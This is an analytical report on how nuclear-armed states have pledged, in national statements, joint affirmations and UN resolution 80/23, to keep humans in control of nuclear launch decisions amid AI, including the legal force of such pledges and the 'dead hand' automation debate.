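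Under the statement of policy that follows, AI "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards in three areas: the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions. The second would cover software that checks whether a launch order is genuine. But the section contains no prohibition, penalty or spending limit.

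Supporters have described the provision in the FY2025 NDAA as stronger than it is. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says the law keeps final authorization "firmly under human control", but the provision's "should not" wording doesn't guarantee that. The article also calls the provision the first US policy on AI in nuclear command and control, although the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review came two years earlier. The provision's main use is probably political, since a member of Congress can quote it at a hearing and ask an official to explain a departure from it.

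A stronger bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, had already failed. Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House introduced it in April 2023. It would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was not under "meaningful human control". The American Institute of Physics's summary of the bill lists 20 Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors. Markey said in a press release, reprinted by the local news site Framingham Source, that the bill would protect nuclear command and control from "any future change in policy", which the posture review could not prevent.

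*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defense act for fiscal 2027 would categorically ban the military from using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Most of the surrounding language on autonomous weapons came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the committee's base text.

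The ban would apply only to the decision. In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out, so software could still assess warnings and draw up strike options. The House committee's less detailed version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and give it more discretion over the contents.

Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that, as of mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee. The act had not become law by early December. If the ban survives, American law will prohibit autonomous nuclear use, whereas section 1638 only states a policy, and a president could not cancel the prohibition alone. A president might still argue that Congress may not tell a commander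 in chief how to carry out a nuclear order, but a statute would at least force the president to make that argument openly.

The ban would matter more now than it would have in 2023. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, a dispute followed with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Trump's June memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system the military depends on. Under these rules, a company can't count on its contract to keep its model out of a nuclear launch system. Any legal limit therefore has to come from Congress or the president, and section 1638 does not supply one.

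### Britain and France

Britain made its pledge before the American review, in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022. The government promised that, however it used AI in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". It also strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make similar commitments. The word "political", which the later formula lacks, implies that elected leaders keep control, not merely some officer.

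Two months later, Britain, France and the United States submitted their joint working paper to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference. Each government described its own conduct, and none made its promise conditional on the other two. The paper is the main text of France's pledge. The Arms Control Association's record includes no earlier separate French pledge, and France's report to the 2026 conference referred back to August 2022 under a heading on control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. Britain and France both endorsed the Seoul Blueprint in 2024.

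French and British restraint has lasted about as long as the American pledge, but neither country has published an equivalent of the American framework that Trump rescinded. Their governments may never have written one, or they may be keeping it secret.

### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Russia was late to address nuclear weapons specifically. In earlier comments to the United Nations, it discussed military AI in general and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for a decision to use force. The Arms Control Association quotes a machine translation of Russia's report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, in which Russia says it ensures that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field, with strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders.

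Russia described its current practice but did not say it would continue. The word "decisive" also allows for a system like Perimeter in which leaders hand over authority in advance. The statement is still useful because Russia, which has resisted detailed language on human control in international texts, has now told the treaty's other members that people play the decisive role in its own nuclear forces.

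China's unilateral statements are less specific. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called it essential that humans take "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". These systems presumably include nuclear missiles, although the quoted passage does not say so. The Chinese commitment that names nuclear weapons is the 2024 joint affirmation with the United States.

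In February 2026, Indian Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating forum in Geneva, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The statement names nuclear weapons and concerns the future, but it covers only decisions. India's foreign secretary is the senior civil servant in the foreign ministry, not a minister, which is relevant to whether the statement could legally bind India.

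Pakistan has endorsed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons without explicitly promising to maintain it. In comments to the United Nations on military AI, it noted that some states had committed themselves to meaningful human control over these decisions, and called this "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". The natural reading is that Pakistan means to accept the principle itself, since a government that urges a principle on others usually does. However, if "nuclear-weapon states" has its treaty meaning of the five recognized powers, the appeal does not include Pakistan. Pakistan also endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, which commits its supporters in more general terms.

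### Israel and North Korea

The Arms Control Association's state-by-state record, last reviewed in July 2026, has no entry for Israel or North Korea. A pledge is difficult for Israel because it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and a promise about who would decide to use them would come close to an admission. Unless Israel gives up this policy, it could at most support a general statement about all weapons.

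In contrast to these pledges, North Korea's parliament adopted a law on nuclear forces in September 2022 that provides for a nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. In the state news agency's English version, the strike would follow "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance. The same article gives the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons.

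The word "automatically" could refer to officers with standing orders to fire rather than to a machine. Podvig thinks the Soviet Union actually had that arrangement. The law is fairly clearly meant to convince enemies that killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear strike. This threat is stronger if outsiders believe that no person left could hesitate, and a pledge of human control would weaken it. North Korea therefore has a reason to withhold a pledge that the other eight states mostly do not share. Although the law is a statute, it does little to restrain Kim, because the parliament does not act against his wishes.

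### The American call of May 2024

American advisers originally wanted states to make matching pledges. In January 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted Washington to hold separate talks with Russia and China on how AI affects crisis stability. The Biden administration made its own pledge in 2022 without waiting for either country.

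On May 2, 2024, Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, told an online briefing that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control, as had Britain and France. Reuters quoted him as saying that the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". He called the principle "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour" and said such a statement would be welcome among the five recognized nuclear powers.

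Dean did not say what the United States would do if they refused, set a deadline, or attach any condition to the American pledge. He asked for reciprocity after the United States had already given up anything it might have traded for it. This makes sense if the government would have kept humans in charge anyway, because a threat to automate in response to Russian silence would have been dangerous and hard to believe.

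None of the other national statements contains a condition either. Britain encouraged others to follow and Pakistan urged them to, but neither said that its own position depended on the response. Governments often attach conditions to nuclear promises, so these states probably left them out because they judged that keeping a human in charge is in their own interest. They may also have seen no need for conditions because they can drop the pledges at will.

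China joined the United States in the affirmation of November 2024, about six months after Dean spoke, and Russia made its statement in a 2026 conference report. The American request may have had some influence. The timing could equally reflect China's wish for something to announce at a summit and the reason all five powers had to present themselves as responsible at the 2026 conference.

### When a declaration binds in law

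The leading authority on when a unilateral promise binds a government is the International Court of Justice's 1974 judgment in the Nuclear Tests cases, which concerned French nuclear testing. Because France took no part in the proceedings, it never told the court whether it meant its statements to be binding, and the judges had to infer this from what French officials had said elsewhere.

The International Court of Justice considered a series of French statements made over about four months. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing's office issued a communiqué in June 1974, and he spoke at a press conference in July. The defense minister gave a television interview in August and a press conference in October, and the foreign minister addressed the UN General Assembly in between. The court treated these statements as a whole and found, by nine votes to six, that France had undertaken an obligation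 to stop atmospheric tests, that Australia and New Zealand had therefore got what they wanted, and that there was nothing left to decide.

The court held that a pledge needs no reply, acceptance or return promise to be binding, which makes it easy for a state to bind itself. But it also required that the state intend to be bound, and it called for a restrictive reading of any statement that limits a state's freedom of action. Judge Federico de Castro, dissenting, saw no sign that France had meant to create an obligation with the force of a treaty. His objection has some weight, because a government that refuses to appear in court is unlikely to take on a legal duty voluntarily.

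Later judgments have been more cautious. Mali's head of state had said in a press interview that he would accept a commission's ruling on the border with Burkina Faso, wherever it put the line. In 1986 a chamber of the court decided that this did not bind Mali, because the two countries could easily have made a formal agreement. France had been in a different position in 1974, since negotiating a settlement with Australia and New Zealand might have undermined its claim that the tests were lawful.

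In 2006 the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that works on codifying international law, drew the case law together in ten Guiding Principles on unilateral declarations. The tests that matter here are:

- The declaration must be public and show a will to be bound.
- The speaker must have authority. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers always have it, and other representatives may have it within their own field.
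- The terms must be clear and specific, and any doubt about their scope counts in favor of a narrow reading.
- The content, the circumstances and the reactions of other states all help to determine the legal effect.
- A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily.

The American, British and French statements are public, because all three governments published them. A judge would probably also accept that the statements came from bodies with the authority to speak for their states. The U.S. Department of Defense produced the US posture review, and Britain's defense ministry produced its strategy. Nuclear command is clearly within a defense ministry's field, and the International Court of Justice took the French defense minister's remarks into account in 1974. National delegations submitted the 2022 working paper at a treaty conference, where they were presenting their governments'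 positions to other states.

The pledges on human control are less clear than France's 1974 promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests after that year's series, which anyone with the right instruments could verify. The 2022 formula covers "critical" actions but does not list them. Britain's wording is firmer, because "at all times" and "regardless of any use of AI" leave few gaps, but "human political control" has no agreed meaning. Still, a machine that launched a nuclear weapon without any human decision would violate all three pledges on human control, and a court could enforce that much without resolving the unclear parts.

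The pledges most likely do not show an intention to be legally bound. The American sentence appears in a type of document that new presidents have routinely replaced, as Congress and foreign governments know. The British sentence is in a strategy written to explain to a domestic audience how the ministry will use AI. France has stated its position mainly in the working paper, whose title refers to "principles and responsible practices", and governments usually choose such words for political commitments. Dean's phrase "norm of responsible behaviour" is similar. The reasoning in the Mali case also applies, since the three governments could have drawn up a binding text among themselves and did not.

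There is some evidence on the other side. Dean also spoke of a "clear and strong commitment", and the United States repeated its promise to the treaty conference in 2026 under a president of the other party. Repetition by several officials helped persuade the court in 1974. Each further statement to other governments makes it a little harder for Washington to say it was only describing its policy at the time.

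The circumstances suggest that the pledges are political rather than legally binding. In 1974, Australia and New Zealand were suing France over the atmospheric nuclear tests it promised to end. No one was suing the United States, Britain or France over AI in 2022, and no state appears to have claimed since then that it relies on their pledges as legal obligations. The case for a legal obligation would be stronger if China announced that it was limiting automation because the American pledge bound the United States, and the United States did not object.

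None of the three statements is likely to be legally binding. The working paper has the context that best supports a binding commitment, because the governments addressed it to their treaty partners, but Britain's strategy has the best wording for one. A single text that combined that context and wording and came from a head of government would come much closer to being binding.

A state could not arbitrarily withdraw a binding pledge. Under the Guiding Principles, whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on any terms the state set for revoking the pledge, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. A change of president or prime minister would not justify withdrawal. A rival's move to automated launch might, although the government would have to make that argument publicly.

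The pledge would be hard to enforce at the International Court of Justice. France withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction in January 1974, while the Nuclear Tests case was still pending, and the United States withdrew its own in the mid-1980s. Britain still gives general consent, but since 2017 it has excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognized nuclear powers also agree to take part.

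## Joint statements and United Nations votes

When governments make separate pledges, each chooses its own words and none has to accept what another has promised. In a joint statement, two governments agree to the same wording, which either can quote to the other in a dispute. The joint text is usually narrower because it can include only what the less willing government will accept.

### The US-China affirmation

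China and the United States took about a year to agree on one sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. In November 2023, days before Presidents Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, the *South China Morning Post* reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and out of the control of nuclear warheads. The presidents made no such pledge, but they agreed that officials from both countries would discuss the risks of AI, and those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024.

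The United States and China discussed nuclear weapons through a separate channel. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, senior officials from both countries met in Washington in November 2023 to discuss reducing nuclear risk. China suspended arms control talks in July 2024 to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the officials who might have worked out the details were no longer holding talks, and Biden had two months left in office.

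The leaders signed no document, and each government published its own summary of the meeting. The White House summary put the sentence on nuclear weapons next to one about developing military AI prudently.

Most of the new commitment in the affirmation came from China, since the United States had already promised more in its 2022 review. A year later, the UN General Assembly took note of the affirmation in resolution 80/23 and urged "other similar explicit declarations". Mexico, which drafted the resolution, could use the affirmation to present human control as a principle that two rivals already shared.

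The Trump administration has kept to the substance of the 2024 Lima affirmation. In October 2025 it joined France and the United Kingdom in a statement at the United Nations, *Explanation of vote* (2025), which restated a formula the three allies had first used in 2022. That formula is broader than the Lima sentence and includes everything in it. But the United States made this promise alongside two allies, and China cannot tell from it whether the administration still regards the Lima affirmation as a shared undertaking.

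The Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) reports that Trump proposed to Xi a pact to cap the warheads of the United States, Russia and China, and said afterwards that Xi had responded very positively. The Pentagon estimates that China has more than 600 operational warheads and that the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Such a pact could include a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, but would not need one.

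### Summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action. Its supporters said it was "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* notes that the United States endorsed the Blueprint. Britain, France and Pakistan also endorsed it, but China did not.

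About 60 governments endorsed the Seoul formula, most of them without nuclear weapons. Endorsement can still matter for those that host parts of another country's nuclear system. The American warning radar in Greenland, for example, stands on Danish territory. The formula covers actions critical to *informing* a nuclear decision, so a government that hosts such a radar has some reason to ask what software processes its data.

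Support shrank at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration. The United States joined China in not endorsing it, so the declaration lacks the support of the two governments that lead in military AI. The US endorsement of the earlier Seoul text is still on record.

### How Mexico drafted resolution 80/23

The United Nations took up the subject separately in 2025, with a resolution that *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes as the General Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. Mexico began consultations on a draft in July and presented it on October 30 to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every member state has a seat. According to the automatic transcript in *First Committee, 21st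 plenary meeting* (UN Transcripts, 2025), the Mexican delegate stressed that the draft would cost nothing and set up no new process. This was a selling point in a year when, according to *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025), a shortage of UN cash made delegations scrutinize the cost of every proposal.

Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta sponsored the draft with Mexico from the start. Ten more countries joined them: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. None of the 16 has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested them in Kiribati.

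The preamble describes two ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war. AI-driven decision-making could weaken human oversight, distort the information people use and shorten the time they have to respond, especially near a decision to launch. An AI system could also malfunction, be exploited by an intruder, or produce false or misleading results because of biases in its data and design. Either could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorized nuclear use.

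Mexico also included the nuclear powers' own promises in the preamble. One paragraph cites the US-China affirmation, and the next cites the "long-standing policy" of Britain and France. The United States had also signed up to the British-French wording in 2022, but the drafters attributed it only to Britain and France.

The first two of the four operative paragraphs contain the demand for human control and the call for published national policies. In the third, the Assembly asks disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty members to develop "common understandings" and confidence-building measures. The fourth puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session.

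Mexico softened the text before the vote. Egypt voted for it but regretted that the draft had given up much of its ambition on disarmament and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back", according to the United Nations transcript of November 3. Switzerland praised the same changes and said they had contributed to its vote in favor. The concessions therefore gained support, but only among countries without nuclear weapons.

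### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft on October 31, 2025, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare dates the vote to November 6, but the UN General Assembly's official *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records it at the October 31 meeting, and delegates were already explaining their votes on November 3. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on December 1 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. A United Nations summary of that meeting lists the Central African Republic as the additional opponent.

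No nuclear-armed state voted in favor. The First Committee also voted separately on two paragraphs, which shows more about what each government disliked.

| | Preamble on AI's technical faults | Putting the subject on the 2026 agenda | Whole resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Against | Against | Against |
| **Britain** | Against | Against | Against |
| **France** | Against | Against | Against |
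| **Russia** | Against | Against | Against |
| **Israel** | Against | Against | Against |
| **North Korea** | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| **China** | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| **India** | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| **Pakistan** | In favor | Abstained | Abstained |
| **All states (for, against, abstaining)** | 94-8-47 | 101-7-43 | 115-8-44 |

The other two states that voted against the whole text were Argentina and Burundi. The 44 states that abstained included Japan, South Korea and 29 of NATO's 32 members, all except the three with nuclear weapons. Australia was the only country under American nuclear protection to vote in favor.

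Among these allies, Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the whole resolution but voted to put the subject on the next year's agenda. South Korea had hosted the Seoul summit a year earlier, yet it voted against the paragraph on AI's technical faults and abstained on the rest. The Netherlands, which had hosted the first summit, abstained throughout. Both countries had endorsed human control over nuclear decisions in a forum they had created, so they presumably agreed with the principle but probably gave more weight to their closest nuclear-armed ally's opposition to the resolution.

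Bjertén and Varella, writing for the disarmament program of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, see "grave danger" in nuclear-armed states and some of their allies voting against the text or abstaining. The resolution does lack support where it is most needed. But the vote is poor evidence that any of these governments plans to automate a launch, since four of them restated their commitment to human decisions in the same few days.

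### Why the United States, Britain and France voted no

The three allies explained their position in a joint statement covering nine drafts, with three sentences on this one. They said they could not support it and repeated their commitment to human control. The only reason they gave was that the text did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI.

This complaint is partly justified. The preamble mentions benefits, but mainly for disarmament, where AI might help to verify that states have dismantled weapons or make their arsenals more transparent. It does not mention that AI might catch a false alarm, the benefit that matters most to people who run warning systems.

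Concern that the text was one-sided cannot fully explain the abstentions. Australia also wanted more about the opportunities AI may bring, and Switzerland thought the text could have shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but both voted in favor. Japan and India had similar concerns and abstained. A government that agreed with the principle but found the text one-sided could have voted in favor or abstained.

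The vote on the agenda paragraph is more revealing, because that paragraph only provides for the Assembly to discuss the subject again and makes no claim about AI. The three governments still opposed it, which suggests that they objected to the forum, where some 190 states without nuclear weapons can outvote those that have them.

They may have had other reasons they did not give. The resolution covers whole command and control systems, not just the "critical" actions in their own formula. Three of its four operative paragraphs also include the words "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which tie human control to disarmament. In the same joint statement, the three complained that several other drafts misrepresented the balance of obligations in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

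The call for published policies should have troubled the three states least, because the Assembly addressed it to nuclear-weapon states "that have not yet done so" and all three had published pledges by 2022. But the Assembly also asked for policies "operationalizing" human control, which would mean showing how the principle works in practice. Britain and France have made public much less than that.

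The United States had a broader objection to the United Nations dealing with AI. In its *Explanation of vote* on a separate resolution about military AI, the American delegation said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The United States had voted for a similar resolution the year before. Five countries opposed the military AI resolution, but Britain and France did not, so they do not seem to share the American view, and their votes on the nuclear text need a different explanation.

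The American vote is also less informative because the United States opposed so much that autumn. It was the only country to vote against the resolution on the nuclear test ban treaty, and it forced votes on texts that the committee had passed by consensus for years. On November 3 its delegate told the committee that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". The United States blamed China and Russia for not engaging in serious arms control.

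### Russia's objections

Russia's delegate gave a fuller explanation and urged other countries to vote no as well. According to UN Transcripts, the delegate made two arguments. One was that it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider question of strategic stability, meaning the conditions under which no nuclear power has reason to strike first. Russia wanted these discussions to take place mainly among states that have nuclear weapons.

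Russia also argued that any commitment would be speculative and open to different readings until governments agree on what "artificial intelligence" and "human control" mean.

The second point is partly right, since the existing wordings cover different things. But the resolution's third paragraph calls for the common understandings that Russia said were missing. Russia could have supported that work and asked for softer language elsewhere. A few months later, its report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference used the phrase "decisive role" for human judgment without defining it, so the lack of agreed terms did not stop Russia from making a statement.

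Its first argument is stronger. How a warning system passes information to a leader is among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and governments are unlikely to discuss it in front of 193 delegations. Non-nuclear states can reply that a nuclear war started by a software error would kill their people too. Australia tried to accommodate both views. It voted for the resolution, called the nuclear-weapon states "integral to any future discussions", and encouraged Mexico to keep engaging them.

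### China, India and Pakistan

India gave the clearest explanation for abstaining. Its delegate told the committee that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", three months before India's foreign secretary made a similar promise in Geneva. But India thought the subject needed more deliberation because states did not yet share an understanding of the main concepts. It also argued that AI could improve nuclear command and control, and objected to stigmatizing a whole technology. India therefore accepts that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but keeps its freedom to use AI in the systems that support that decision.

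China and Pakistan both spoke about the nuclear drafts on October 30, but neither mentioned this one, so their reasons can only be inferred from what they said about other texts.

In its statement that day, China attacked a Japanese resolution. Among other things, it complained that some countries wanted to turn nuclear transparency into a uniform standard, and it said each state should decide for itself what to disclose. Mexico's text asks nuclear-weapon states to publish their policies and report on how they carry them out, which China would probably dislike. But the reporting is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security", which may be why China abstained rather than voting no. Mexico's text also quotes a promise by Xi, which would have made a vote against it awkward.

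Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the paragraph on AI's technical faults, so it evidently agrees that the danger is real. Its difficulty may be with the proposed follow-up, since the resolution sends part of the work to meetings of members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan has never joined the treaty, and it reminded the committee that it does not consider itself bound by anything the treaty's conferences conclude.

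North Korea abstained on both paragraphs and then voted against the text as a whole. Its 2022 law on automatic nuclear strikes is hard to reconcile with a demand for human control over nuclear command systems. Israel voted against the draft in every vote, and discussed other resolutions in its speeches on October 30 and November 3.

### Whether the resolution could become law

The Assembly used the word "demands", which is strong language for a body that can only make recommendations on disarmament. A resolution can still have some legal effect over time as evidence of customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept a duty to do so.

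In its 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of using nuclear weapons, which the General Assembly had requested, the International Court of Justice considered whether the Assembly's long series of resolutions condemning nuclear use had established a legal rule against it. The court found that the resolutions showed deep concern but did not establish a rule, partly because substantial numbers of states had voted against them or abstained.

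Resolution 80/23 faces the same difficulty in a worse form, because the states that would have to obey the rule are the ones that withheld their support. As far as outsiders know, all nine nuclear-armed states keep people in charge of launch decisions, and most have said so publicly. Their conduct might have helped to create such a rule if they had accepted that they were obliged to act this way, but they have not.

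The three Western powers are alert to the risk of acquiring duties through customary law. In their joint statement they rejected "any argument" that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons reflects or contributes to it. They made no such remark about Mexico's resolution, but voting against it has the same effect. They also described human control as their own "commitment", which kept it a voluntary policy.

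This could slowly change if the Assembly adopted a similar text every year and the nuclear-armed states moved from opposing it to abstaining and then to voting in favor. A lawyer would eventually have a case. That is why the vote to put the subject back on the agenda matters, and it may be another reason five nuclear-armed states opposed it.

### What followed in 2026

The resolution's first test was the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in spring 2026. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a reference work on the treaty, reprints the resolution's operative paragraphs but omits the preamble, where the Assembly cited the nuclear powers' existing promises. A delegate who relied on the book would have seen the demand but not the evidence that four of the five recognized nuclear powers had already accepted much of it.

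At that conference, several governments did part of what the Assembly had urged, despite having voted against the resolution. The United States and Russia described the human role in their nuclear decisions in national reports, and France referred to its 2022 commitment. The resolution may have prompted some of this, but it is at least as likely that the treaty's members expected reports from the nuclear powers anyway, and that a sentence on AI was an easy way to look responsible.

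*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, published by the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi in April 2026, describes the resolution as a cautious step toward reducing risk, limited by rivalry among the powers, uneven commitments, and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The national reports support the point about uneven commitments. Each government again chose its own wording, and the reports brought them no closer to a common text.

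Two further discussions at the United Nations were due in 2026. The separate military AI resolution, which the United States had turned against, provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. Klare reports that the UN's disarmament office was to summarize them for the Assembly in the autumn. These exchanges cover military AI as a whole, so nuclear command shares the three days with drones, targeting software and the laws of war. Mexico's resolution put the nuclear question on the provisional agenda of the 81st session, which opened in September. Supporters can propose a new text there, but the agenda item does not oblige anyone to negotiate.

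A smaller forum would suit Russia's argument better, and the United States has suggested one. In February 2026, after the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired, a senior US official said that the "next logical, natural step" was to extend arms control talks to the five recognized nuclear powers. The official added that talks between two countries or among another group were also possible, according to an AFP report carried by Space War. The five have issued joint statements before, including a January 2022 declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

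A Chinese official responded that it was "not fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to join three-way talks, because its arsenal was not comparable to those of the two largest nuclear powers. This objection makes sense for a cap on warheads, since a common limit could either keep China's arsenal smaller or allow it to grow. The objection is much weaker for human control, because a promise about who decides on nuclear use restricts a state with 600 warheads no more than one with 5,000. China accepted this in Lima, when it agreed to the same sentence as the United States without asking for any change in the size of either arsenal.

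A statement by the five would still leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India and Pakistan have endorsed the principle and could probably support a similar text if the five did not present it as an obligation under a treaty that neither has joined. Israel and North Korea would be much harder to include, for the same reasons that they have not made pledges of their own.

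## Whether one state's restraint depends on what its rivals do

No national pledge on human control lapses if a rival automates its forces. But the governments that made these pledges have urged others to follow, and some American strategists believe that Russian and Chinese weapons may force the United States to automate.

### The two positions

People who think restraint pays whatever rivals do can argue as follows:

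1. Any automated launch system has some chance of firing when there has been no attack.
2. The victim would probably retaliate, so the system's owner would suffer for the error.
3. A state can make retaliation certain in other ways, such as keeping missiles on submarines.
4. None of this changes when a rival automates.

On this view each state should keep people in charge for its own sake, without waiting for anyone else's promise.

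People who think rivals can force a response begin with deterrence:

1. An enemy holds back only if it expects retaliation.
2. To retaliate, leaders must detect an attack, decide, and send an order before the attack kills them or cuts their links to the forces.
3. Faster and stealthier weapons will leave too little time for this.
4. No other remedy is good enough.
5. A machine could respond in time.

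Both camps can accept that machines make mistakes and that deterrence depends on retaliation, but they disagree about how much warning time the new weapons remove and whether a state can guarantee retaliation without a machine.

### The case for an American "dead hand"

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued for automation in *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They write that a Soviet land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, but an engineer they quote thinks a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at over five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Under their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, select one of those responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

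Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives and found drawbacks in all of them. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first if intelligence indicated a coming attack, or place missiles near its rivals' borders until they agreed to negotiate. They also conceded that AI's failures are "numerous" and said their main concern was not which option the government chose. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, acknowledged that the response had been mostly critical and explained that the title was meant to attract readers.

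They object to relying on surviving forces partly because many Americans would die in the first strike. But automated retaliation would not stop the incoming missiles either. It could save those lives only by deterring the attack, which surviving forces also do, or by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired. Their stronger objection is that a first strike might kill the country's leaders and cut off their communications. But they do not discuss the American missile submarines already at sea.

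O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes the claim about warning time. Russia's Avangard glider is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long flight and so gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon underwater vehicle could threaten ports but not the command center in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades. O'Brien does not separately address the six-minute hypersonic cruise missile, which is the best example for the other side, although Lowther and McGiffin described such missiles as still in development.

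O'Brien also doubts that a machine could judge an attack correctly, because an enemy would feed false data to American sensors before a war and destroy sensors and communication links once it began. AI has become far more capable since he wrote this in 2019, which weakens his general doubts about the technology. His point about lost data still holds, because better software cannot recover a reading that a destroyed satellite never sent.

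Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, responded to the worry about accidents with a more detailed design. Several different kinds of algorithms would have to agree before the system passed on an assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed. The president could keep the system in manual mode, where it would only suggest the response chosen in advance, or switch it to automatic in a crisis and tell the enemy about the switch.

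Requiring algorithms to agree reduces false alarms but makes them less likely to confirm a real attack. Suppose each of three algorithms raises a false alarm in one test out of 1,000 and misses 5% of real attacks. If their errors are independent, all three will raise a false alarm together only once in a billion tests. But about 14% of real attacks will be missed by at least one algorithm, and a person will then have to decide with even less time left. If all three depend on the same faulty sensor, their errors are not independent and the false alarm rate could return to one in 1,000.

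The best part of the 2024 proposal is that the president studies possible attacks in peacetime. A president who has done this is likely to choose better than one who first sees the options with ten minutes left. Manual mode provides this benefit and leaves the decision with a person.

In a 1960 essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the American economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A false alarm is survivable because someone can decide not to act on it. When a system responds automatically, nobody makes that decision after the alarm, so an accident could start a war by itself.

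In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019) think that rivals are probably adding AI to their command systems and that the United States must respond, but not with a dead hand. They identified 99 parts of the American system from public sources and judged about 39% of them plausible candidates for deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. They worry that errors could build up as each part passes information to the next.

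### Fear of surprise attack

The idea that one side's haste makes the other hastier long predates this debate. Schelling (1980) analyzed it in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, using the example of a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither man wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to.

Schelling found that two sides' fears of surprise attack do not always reinforce each other. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Both sides know the chance that the other will attack without good reason. If that chance is below one half for each of them, both do best to hold back, and if it is above one half for either, both attack. Neither result changes when each side also considers the other's fears.

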